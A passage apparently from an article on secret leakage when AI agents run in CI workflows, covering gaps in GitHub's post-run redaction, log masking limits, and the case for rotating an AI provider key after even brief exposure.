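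The guidance is also unclear about a secret that appears briefly in an agent's output before something removes it. GitHub's tool searches for exact copies of known secrets after the agent has finished and replaces all but the first three characters. The tool would miss an encoded secret, and the agent may already have sent the original to the model's provider during the run. OWASP recommends masking sensitive values in logs, but Houwing recounts a 2021 warning from GitHub's security researchers that code in a workflow can print a masked secret in another form.

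None of these pages covers whether the owner should replace a key after such an exposure. The date library's repository token soon expires, but the maintainers should replace the AI provider's key even if the comment containing it was public for only a few seconds.
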